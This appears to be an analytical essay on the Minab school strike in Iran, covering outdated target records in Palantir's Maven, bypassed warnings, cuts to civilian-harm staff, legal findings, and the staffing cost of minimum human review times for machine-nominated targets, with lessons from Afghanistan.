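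According to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, intelligence officers are supposed to check old target records from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's imagery and other data. The article also reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

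Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, CNN's sources said, and analysts had not updated every record before the attack. They started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed locations largely unverified. That order makes sense for protecting American forces, since a missile launcher can move and fire back, but less sense for protecting civilians. A fixed building can change from a barracks to a school, and because it stays where it is, a commander loses less by waiting a day to check it.

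The update would not have taken much staff time. At twenty minutes each, 42 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The actual total would have been higher, because some sites need longer and staff prepared more targets than they struck on the first day, but it would still have been small compared with the months of planning that Caine described.

### Warnings that commanders set aside

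Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems contained warnings that some Iranian target records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. "It was obviously old info," one source said. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

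If the account is right, this is the clearest example of a bypassed check in the campaign. American doctrine already has commands set a cut-off date for the intelligence behind each target. The commanders reportedly had this sensible rule and a working alert but went ahead anyway. That weakens the argument that doctrine and a commander's judgement are enough.

The commanders had a military reason to hurry. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Hitting many targets at once can protect American forces from retaliation. But the administration chose the date of the attack and demanded its scale, which left less time to finalise targets. By Human Rights Watch's reasoning, a force cannot use time pressure it created as an excuse.

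It is unclear exactly what the commanders saw. Aydogan describes alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, while a later Common Dreams article describes messages telling senior officials that the intelligence behind the target list needed fresh vetting. An alert on the school's own record would have pointed to a particular building, whereas a general message about the list would have left commanders to choose between delaying the whole opening attack and accepting an unknown number of errors. If analysts had left most fixed sites unverified, alerts probably appeared on so many records that they no longer helped anyone decide which to check first.

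A rule that only repeats the warning would have the same weakness. Software could instead block an old record from the strike list until someone attached an image from, say, the past 30 days and wrote down what the building was being used for. A commander could still order staff to override the block, but they would have to do so for each target, and the log would record who did it.

### Minutes to prepare the list

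In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, according to the officials cited by the Los Angeles Times. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was among the system's recommendations for the first day.

The wrong label may have raised the site's priority as well as letting it through. Central Command gave high priority to the Guard's navy, so a record describing a Guard facility was more likely to reach the top of the list than one describing a disused warehouse.

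The work that Maven shortened included judging how targets fitted the operation's objectives. Staff who spent hours on that might not have asked whether a building's use had changed, so restoring those hours would not have guaranteed that anyone found the school. Slower work does give more people the chance to open a folder and notice something odd, which is a reasonable argument for a minimum review time. At Minab, though, that argument holds only if the folder contained something newer than the old record.

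A random audit suits this kind of failure because the same fault, an outdated record, could affect many entries. If 5 per cent of the fixed sites on the list had changed their use, a random sample of 45 would probably have included at least one, and two analysts could have checked them against new imagery in about a day. But somebody would then have had to halt strikes on every site with an outdated record, which is a hard order to give just before a war. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows what share of the records was wrong.

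### The flag that staff expected

Some people at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence behind potential targets, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Why they expected this is not publicly known. Automation bias can lead people to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, as well as to accept a machine's wrong recommendation. These staff may have assumed the data were current because they saw no warning.

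A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault for the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But they added that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides.

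Contract terms are little protection if the analysts using the software haven't read them. Some former senior military officials now work for Palantir inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they help keep the software running. They may have been well placed to correct the misunderstanding, although no public evidence shows that they knew about it. An on-screen notice with the date of the newest image, or a warning that nobody had checked the data's age, would have been more reliable than the contract or the staff's memory of their training.

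The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that such platforms have functions to flag the age of data and prompt further verification, and that failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Palantir's reply, unless the functions existed but Central Command had not switched them on. The warnings CNN describes may also have been in the databases without appearing in Maven. In that case, analysts who saw no flag in Maven could honestly have believed the records were current while commanders knew they were outdated.

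### The civilian harm team

No member of Central Command's civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and the Pentagon's teams overall to fewer than 20 people. Straight Arrow News reports that Central Command later refilled a few of the posts to help with the campaign.

Officials involved in the inquiry attributed the missing review to a lack of staff and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. More staff alone would therefore not have been enough. The review had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory, so commanders broke no rule by leaving it out.

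A team of ten could have spent twenty minutes on each of 1,000 sites in a little over four working days, and one person could have done the same in about 42. Either the team or the one person could have started with the sites in towns.

Such a review would probably have raised questions about the site, because part of the team's job was to map civilian life around a target, and this school operated openly beside the base. It would at least have given someone a reason to look up what stood inside the fence.

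Until early 2025, Wes Bryant, the retired master sergeant who defends the strike cells used in Iraq and Syria, was a senior adviser in the Pentagon programme that built these teams. He told ProPublica that he could not help thinking of what-ifs as he followed the news from Minab.

It is not publicly known whether anyone watched the site before launch. The building would have looked empty in a photograph taken at night, but an hour of video from an earlier school morning would have shown children arriving.

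### No sign of a software fault

No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned. In March, officials familiar with the inquiry thought that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely, according to Samaa TV. Officials who later spoke to Bloomberg blamed over-reliance on AI, among other things. Both accounts can be true, because the software seems to have correctly processed a wrong record, and people trusted the result.

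Planners could have made the same mistake without software. The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, before Maven existed. The software mainly changed how many old records led to strikes on the first day. If 1 per cent of the records are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets in a day hits one wrong site on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 hits ten. This assumes that the two target lists are equally accurate, but the larger one may well be worse, because planners who can strike only 100 targets will usually choose those they know best.

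### The re-check added afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying facts and for errors that human reviewers may have missed. Some Central Command staff had reportedly assumed that Maven already did roughly this. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

The feature could be valuable because software can compare the dates on thousands of records in the time an analyst needs for one, but it can only compare the records it receives. If the 2019 note is still in an unconnected system, the re-check will miss it, and if every record repeats the same old description, it will find no inconsistency. It is not publicly known whether the feature looks at new imagery. If it does, it could provide something close to a second source, but otherwise it only checks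 the existing records more carefully.

The phrase "some anomalies" also gives little indication of how many errors the feature misses. The Pentagon could test this by planting records that use old data to label known schools and clinics as military sites, then counting how many the feature finds. It would also have to decide what happens to flagged targets. Commanders reportedly set earlier warnings aside, and they could do the same with these unless a flagged target stays off the list until a person outside the operation clears it. A better flag may also make the old misunderstanding more dangerous, because analysts will have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike.

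### The legal findings

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had breached its duty to take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds, a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about an attack that day on a sports hall in Lamerd, where missiles killed 21 people, according to Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

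Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that the Minab strike could not be "a blameless mistake", even if nobody meant to hit a school. Central Command's defence that it made honest mistakes in Iraq and Syria is much weaker for Minab, because commercial satellite companies could have supplied better information.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the duty to verify does not require a fixed list of measures for every strike, but a commander who relies on intelligence services must still assess how reliable their information is. This flexible standard was therefore clear enough for investigators to find a breach afterwards, but it did not stop the strike. A rule requiring a recent image of every building would have been easier for a staff officer to apply on the day.

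### The unpublished report

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, staff finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but nobody had ordered this stage by early July.

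Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. An American official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. The official added that Central Command had received the inquiry's findings in April, and that the delay since then came from the need to examine failures going back years. Even if that is right, other planners needed to hear about an old database entry immediately, whoever was to blame for it.

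In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the inquiry was continuing, although others had described it as all but complete for months. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December.

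The Army has given a report of nearly 400 pages on the 1 March drone attack in Kuwait to the families of six American soldiers who died in it, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The report is heavily redacted, with more than 50 pages blank, but outsiders can read what remains.

Both chambers' drafts of the defence act aim to force the release of the Minab report. The House version would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days do not begin as long as officials describe the inquiry as continuing.

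## Whether the safeguards cancel the military value of machine nomination

The commanders who reportedly set aside warnings about old Iranian target records did so to strike quickly, and speed is a large part of why armies buy nomination software. Carefully reviewing every nomination uses up the time the software saved, but if people review each one in seconds, their approval means little.

Human review would be a greater disadvantage against an enemy that lets machines decide alone. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes review in such a contest, where the two sides' speeds differ by orders of magnitude, as "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls time the most compelling measure of AI in targeting, but says a human commander should remain the final arbiter of lethal force.

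Defenders of current practice reply that there is no dilemma. According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, analysts, lawyers and commanders still carry out their reviews, and the merging of intelligence is the step that has sped up. If that is right, a minimum review time would barely slow such a force, because its staff already take longer than the minimum.

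### Reviewer-hours for 1,000 nominations a day

Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations a day. In the table, five seconds is the minimum review time that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, and 20 seconds is the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each suspect Lavender identified. The 20 minutes and the cap of 25 cases per shift are assumptions.

| Review rule | Reviewer-hours a day | Eight-hour shifts a day |
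|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds each | 1.4 | Less than one |
| 20 seconds each | 5.6 | Less than one |
| 20 minutes each | 333 | 42 |
| 20 minutes each, by two people working separately | 667 | 84 |
| Cap of 25 cases per reviewer | Up to 320 | 40 |

Spending more time on each target need not reduce the number of targets struck, though the dilemma assumes it does. Working in parallel, 42 people can give every nomination twenty minutes and still review 1,000 a day. Each strike happens twenty minutes later, but the daily total stays the same.

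The safeguards add few staff compared with the number the software saves. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American cell for urgent targets had about 2,000 people. CSIS quotes an assessment that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance in exercises in 2023 and 2024 with about 20 people using Maven. Careful double review would add 84 people, for a total of 104, and so use about 4 per cent of the staff saved. Even the 400 or more reviewers needed for the war with China that Deptula describes would equal about a fifth of the 2003 cell.

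The comparison is rough because the corps achieved its result in an exercise, and the larger cell may have done work that the smaller one left to others. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency repeated the claim in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025), but his agency supplies part of the software.

The figure of 42 also depends on nominations arriving evenly and reviewers working every day. If reviewers work five days in seven, the force needs 59. If all 1,000 nominations arrive at dawn, 42 reviewers would need until mid-afternoon to finish, and clearing the queue within an hour would require 333.

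A force can add analysts more easily than officers with the authority to approve strikes. A general who gave each of 1,000 nominations one minute would need nearly 17 hours. Giving each one twenty minutes would require 42 approving officers a day, which in practice means delegating the authority to more junior people, as happened in Gaza. A force could avoid this by applying the twenty-minute rule to analysts and sending the general only disputed or sensitive cases. The general's approval would then depend heavily on the analysts' work, so the rule would have to protect their review in particular.

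### Weapons, aircraft and worthwhile targets

Weapons, aircraft and the supply of worthwhile targets limit how many strikes a force can carry out. In Iran, the average pace of strikes over 38 days was about a third of the first day's. The software presumably did not slow down, so something else probably limited the pace, though officials have not said what.

If a force has enough weapons and aircraft to strike 150 targets a day and its software nominates 1,000, the other 850 nominations cannot increase the number of strikes. They can only improve the choice of which 150 to hit, and that benefit shrinks as the software nominates weaker candidates, as reportedly happened when officers in Gaza lowered the score that Lavender required.

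Such a force does not need to review all 1,000. Suppose 10 per cent of the nominations are wrong, and that a twenty-minute review of each stops half of the wrong ones and rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. Of every 100 nominations, 85.5 right ones and 5 wrong ones would pass. Staff would have to review about 166 of the highest-ranked nominations to fill the day's 150 places, which would take 55 hours of work, or seven reviewers. The table compares this force with one that has weapons to spare but only 100 nominations.

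| | Weapons for 150 targets, plenty of nominations | Plenty of weapons, only 100 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine targets hit without review | 135 | 90 |
| Genuine targets hit with review | 142 | 85.5 |
| Wrong targets hit without review | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong targets hit with review | 8 | 5 |

Review increases the number of genuine targets the force destroys when weapons are scarce, because the force uses fewer weapons on wrong targets such as taxi offices. When nominations are scarce, review makes the force miss some genuine targets. These error rates are invented, and it is unsettled whether a longer review stops half the wrong nominations. If it stopped none, review would slightly reduce the number of genuine targets destroyed in both cases.

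How a command measures success affects whether human review seems to help or hinder it. Marijan warns that deliberation shrinks when people judge an operation by the speed and scale of its targeting. If a command counts targets struck, every refusal is a loss, but some refusals would be gains if it counted confirmed military targets per weapon.

### Gains that survive a slow review

The software does much of its work before anyone opens a target folder, so a slow review does not affect that work. The largest gain is in searching. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day's imagery from its satellites. No army could search that much imagery by hand, however long it allowed for approval.

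Software also spares analysts the work of gathering evidence. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 14 minutes for analysis. If software halved the gathering time, an analyst would have about four hours for analysis, enough to spend 20 minutes on each of 12 nominations.

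A fixed review time reduces the ratio by which software speeds up targeting, but not the time it saves. Suppose staff once needed eight hours to find a target, assemble the evidence and choose a weapon, and the software does this in two minutes. Without review, the work is 240 times faster. If each target also needed a twenty-minute review, with or without the software, the total would fall from 500 minutes to 22, which is only about 23 times faster. The ratio is about nine-tenths smaller, but staff save 478 minutes per target in both cases.

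Staff who use the software's better ranking and fresher data also keep those advantages under the safeguards. The software can list first the nominations most worth a reviewer's time and keep checking the dates on a target's records while the folder awaits review. A review that ends with a check of the newest available image may rest on better information than an instant approval would.

Software may shorten the safeguards too. The Pentagon says its centre for civilian protection developed a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant, and that the time needed to validate such information fell by 97 per cent during an Army exercise. Opinio Juris points out that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that saving time is different from protecting civilians better. The centre itself shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, so fewer people remain to check whether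 the faster results are right.

War on the Rocks (2026) proposes that doctrine specify where software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the process. In the invented case, the software might have to show "vehicle dispatch office" as an alternative to "brigade command post". Reading the alternative takes seconds, but investigating it could take the full twenty minutes.

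### Deliberate, dynamic and defensive targets

The effect of a delay depends mainly on how long the target will stay. If a target is equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that it leaves during a review is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *t* is the length of the review and *T* is the average time such targets stay. The lengths of stay in this table are invented.

| Target | Lost in 5 seconds | Lost in 20 seconds | Lost in 20 minutes |
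|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher that stays 30 minutes on average | 0.3% | 1.1% | 49% |
| Field headquarters that stays 6 hours | 0.02% | 0.09% | 5% |
| Fixed site that stays a month | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0.05% |

For deliberate targets, the safeguards remove almost none of the military value of machine nomination. Staff can review these targets before a campaign begins. Five reviewers dividing 1,000 planned targets among them, at twenty minutes per target, could finish in a little over eight working days, though someone would still have to check each target for changes before the strike.

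Dynamic targets vary in how soon they must be struck. In the invented case, the brigade staff are not due to leave for several hours, which leaves time for several twenty-minute reviews. A review may also cause no delay if the force cannot strike yet. If the nearest armed aircraft is 25 minutes away, a twenty-minute review that starts at once will finish before it arrives.

Launchers are the hard case, because a twenty-minute rule would mean losing almost half of them. A much shorter minimum is easier to defend for launchers, and the best reason is that firing gives clear evidence of what they are, which antennas and parked cars never provide. That reason does not cover a vehicle that the software has classified as a launcher but that has not fired, since it could be a fuel truck.

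Defensive fire against an incoming missile leaves no time for even a brief review of each target. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away arrives in 83 seconds. A five-second pause uses 6 per cent of that time, and 20 seconds uses about a quarter. People therefore have to decide beforehand what the system may shoot at, and then supervise it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the American Navy's Aegis system works this way, and its supervisors can override the automated matching of weapons to targets.

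The group calls its five-second minimum "operationally cheap" but concedes that it would be a disadvantage against an enemy that fights at machine speed. It replies that American forces already live with delays from slow data links and poor communications. That is a fair answer for strikes on people, vehicles and buildings, and the launcher figures support it, but it is little help in judging a delay of twenty minutes.

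An exception for defensive fire should cover only shooting down the incoming missile. Attacking the launch site is an ordinary strike on a place where people may live, even if the force calls it self-defence, as Talon Anvil reportedly did for nearly all its strikes.

### The Afghan restrictions

The best evidence on whether restraint makes a force less effective comes from Afghanistan. International forces reportedly killed 828 civilians there in 2008, and by 2009 American commanders thought civilian deaths were endangering the whole mission. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force, issued a directive whose public text appears in the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*. It allowed air-delivered weapons and artillery against residential compounds only under limited conditions, which remain secret. Troops could still defend themselves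 if they had no other option. McChrystal acknowledged that holding back put soldiers at risk, but argued that alienating Afghans would create far greater risks.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) drew on two visits to Afghanistan by a team with full access to the force. It compared the first half of 2010 with the first half of 2009. The number of civilians killed or wounded from the air fell by about 50 per cent, while the number of troops and operations rose. The number harmed by fixed-wing aircraft supporting troops fell by 73 per cent, and the number harmed by attack helicopters fell by 30 per cent.

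The team did not claim that the directive caused the fall. Total civilian casualties from coalition action stayed roughly level, because checkpoint shootings and ground fire harmed more civilians than before. The total fell only after the team adjusted it for the larger force and its greater activity. Some deadly strikes also followed the directive, including one in Uruzgan in February 2010 that killed 23 civilians in three vehicles.

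The team concluded that a force can often, though not always, reduce civilian harm without compromising its mission or its troops. Its strongest example is a special operations unit that changed how it chose and carried out raids. The team reported that the unit harmed fewer civilians and remained at least as effective, but the Pentagon blacked out most of the supporting chapter before releasing it.

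The second study, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), came from Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the Joint Staff division that collects lessons from operations. It calls the measures taken in Afghanistan a "win-win", with no apparent harm to the mission or increase in friendly casualties. Larry Lewis, who wrote it, had also worked on the first study, so the two are not fully independent.

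General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal in July 2010, later wrote with Christopher Kolenda, a former official, that between 2010 and 2012 civilian casualties caused by the force fell by 41 per cent and American losses in ground engagements by 22 per cent. Those losses might have risen if restraint had put soldiers in much greater danger. But Petraeus was defending his own campaign, and a surge of troops, new training and more work with Afghan units changed the war at the same time. The United Nations linked the fall in all civilian deaths in 2012 partly to less ground fighting and fewer coalition airstrikes.

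Restraint could plausibly help in such a war. *Recounting the Dead*, an analysis of civilian casualties caused by the NATO-led force, reports that insurgents attacked more often in the six weeks after such casualties. It also cites research that Afghans supported the force less after it harmed civilians, but did not withdraw support from the Taliban in the same way when the Taliban did.

### What the soldiers objected to

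Many soldiers thought the restrictions were dangerous. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* reports that officials spoke of concerns that some troops had avoided calling for air power even when it was appropriate. Critics in Congress said the limits put American forces at unnecessary risk. The Department of Defense team found that doubts were strongest among troops below the rank of captain. Some thought that breaking off a fight let the Taliban regroup and kill their comrades later.

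The ground troops' main practical complaint was delay. Most of those interviewed expected to get air support but worried that it would come late. One Army brigade required a major or a more senior officer in an operations centre to clear every weapon dropped from the air. In one fight, a controller on the ground asked for a 2,000-pound bomb because several 500-pound bombs had failed. Staff in the operations centre cheered at the solution, and an officer who had not followed the fight mistook the cheering for aggression and ordered another 500-pound bomb instead. As in this case, a second reviewer who knows less than the first can make a decision worse.

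Other complaints blamed the directive for problems that had other causes. After a deadly ambush at Ganjgal in September 2009, troops blamed it for the lack of air support. A military inquiry found that communications had broken down in the unit's higher headquarters, and the directive would have allowed the strikes. In another case, village elders helped telephone the residents of a compound occupied by insurgents and confirm that they had left before a unit attacked it. The soldiers believed they were breaking the directive, but they had complied with it.

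Some of the extra restraint came from limits added by officers between McChrystal and the troops. Petraeus kept the core restrictions, as The Spokesman-Review's *Petraeus affirms restrictions* reported, but he banned commanders from tightening them without his approval, in an order printed in DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*. A minimum review time would need a similar clause, or each headquarters might add another twenty minutes.

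The misunderstandings are a reason to prefer a clear rule to a general appeal for care. But the 2009 directive was worded much like those of 2007 and 2008, which had failed to prevent major incidents. The Department of Defense team thought the most likely reason for the change was McChrystal's constant attention to the subject. If so, a number in an instruction will achieve little under a commander who does not care about it.

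### How far the Afghan lesson carries over

The Afghan restrictions limited which places troops could bomb, and did not set a time for reviewing target folders. They applied mostly to unplanned fights, where delay is most harmful, so the lack of a measurable military disadvantage there is encouraging for slower review of fixed sites. Lewis also found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, ahead of harm to bystanders near a real enemy. He recommended patience and longer observation where possible, and review of the taxi office in the invented case needs both.

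Holding fire would be riskier in a war against another large army, because a launcher that escapes may fire within the hour, whereas troops who let a few Taliban fighters go could usually fight them another day. The enemy would also depend less on villagers' anger for recruits. The 2010 team expected civilian casualties to matter less in a major war than in a counterinsurgency, though it thought they would still matter politically long after the fighting. Lewis thought his lessons were relevant to major combat too, but particularly to wars in which the enemy hides among civilians.

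CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) goes further, arguing that reducing civilian harm makes force more precise and effective even in the most demanding wars, and gives the enemy less material for propaganda. No war on that scale has yet tested the claim with modern software. The 18th Airborne Corps could test part of it by repeating its targeting exercise with 42 or 84 more reviewers, some false nominations and some launchers that drive away. It could then count the genuine targets lost and the false ones stopped.
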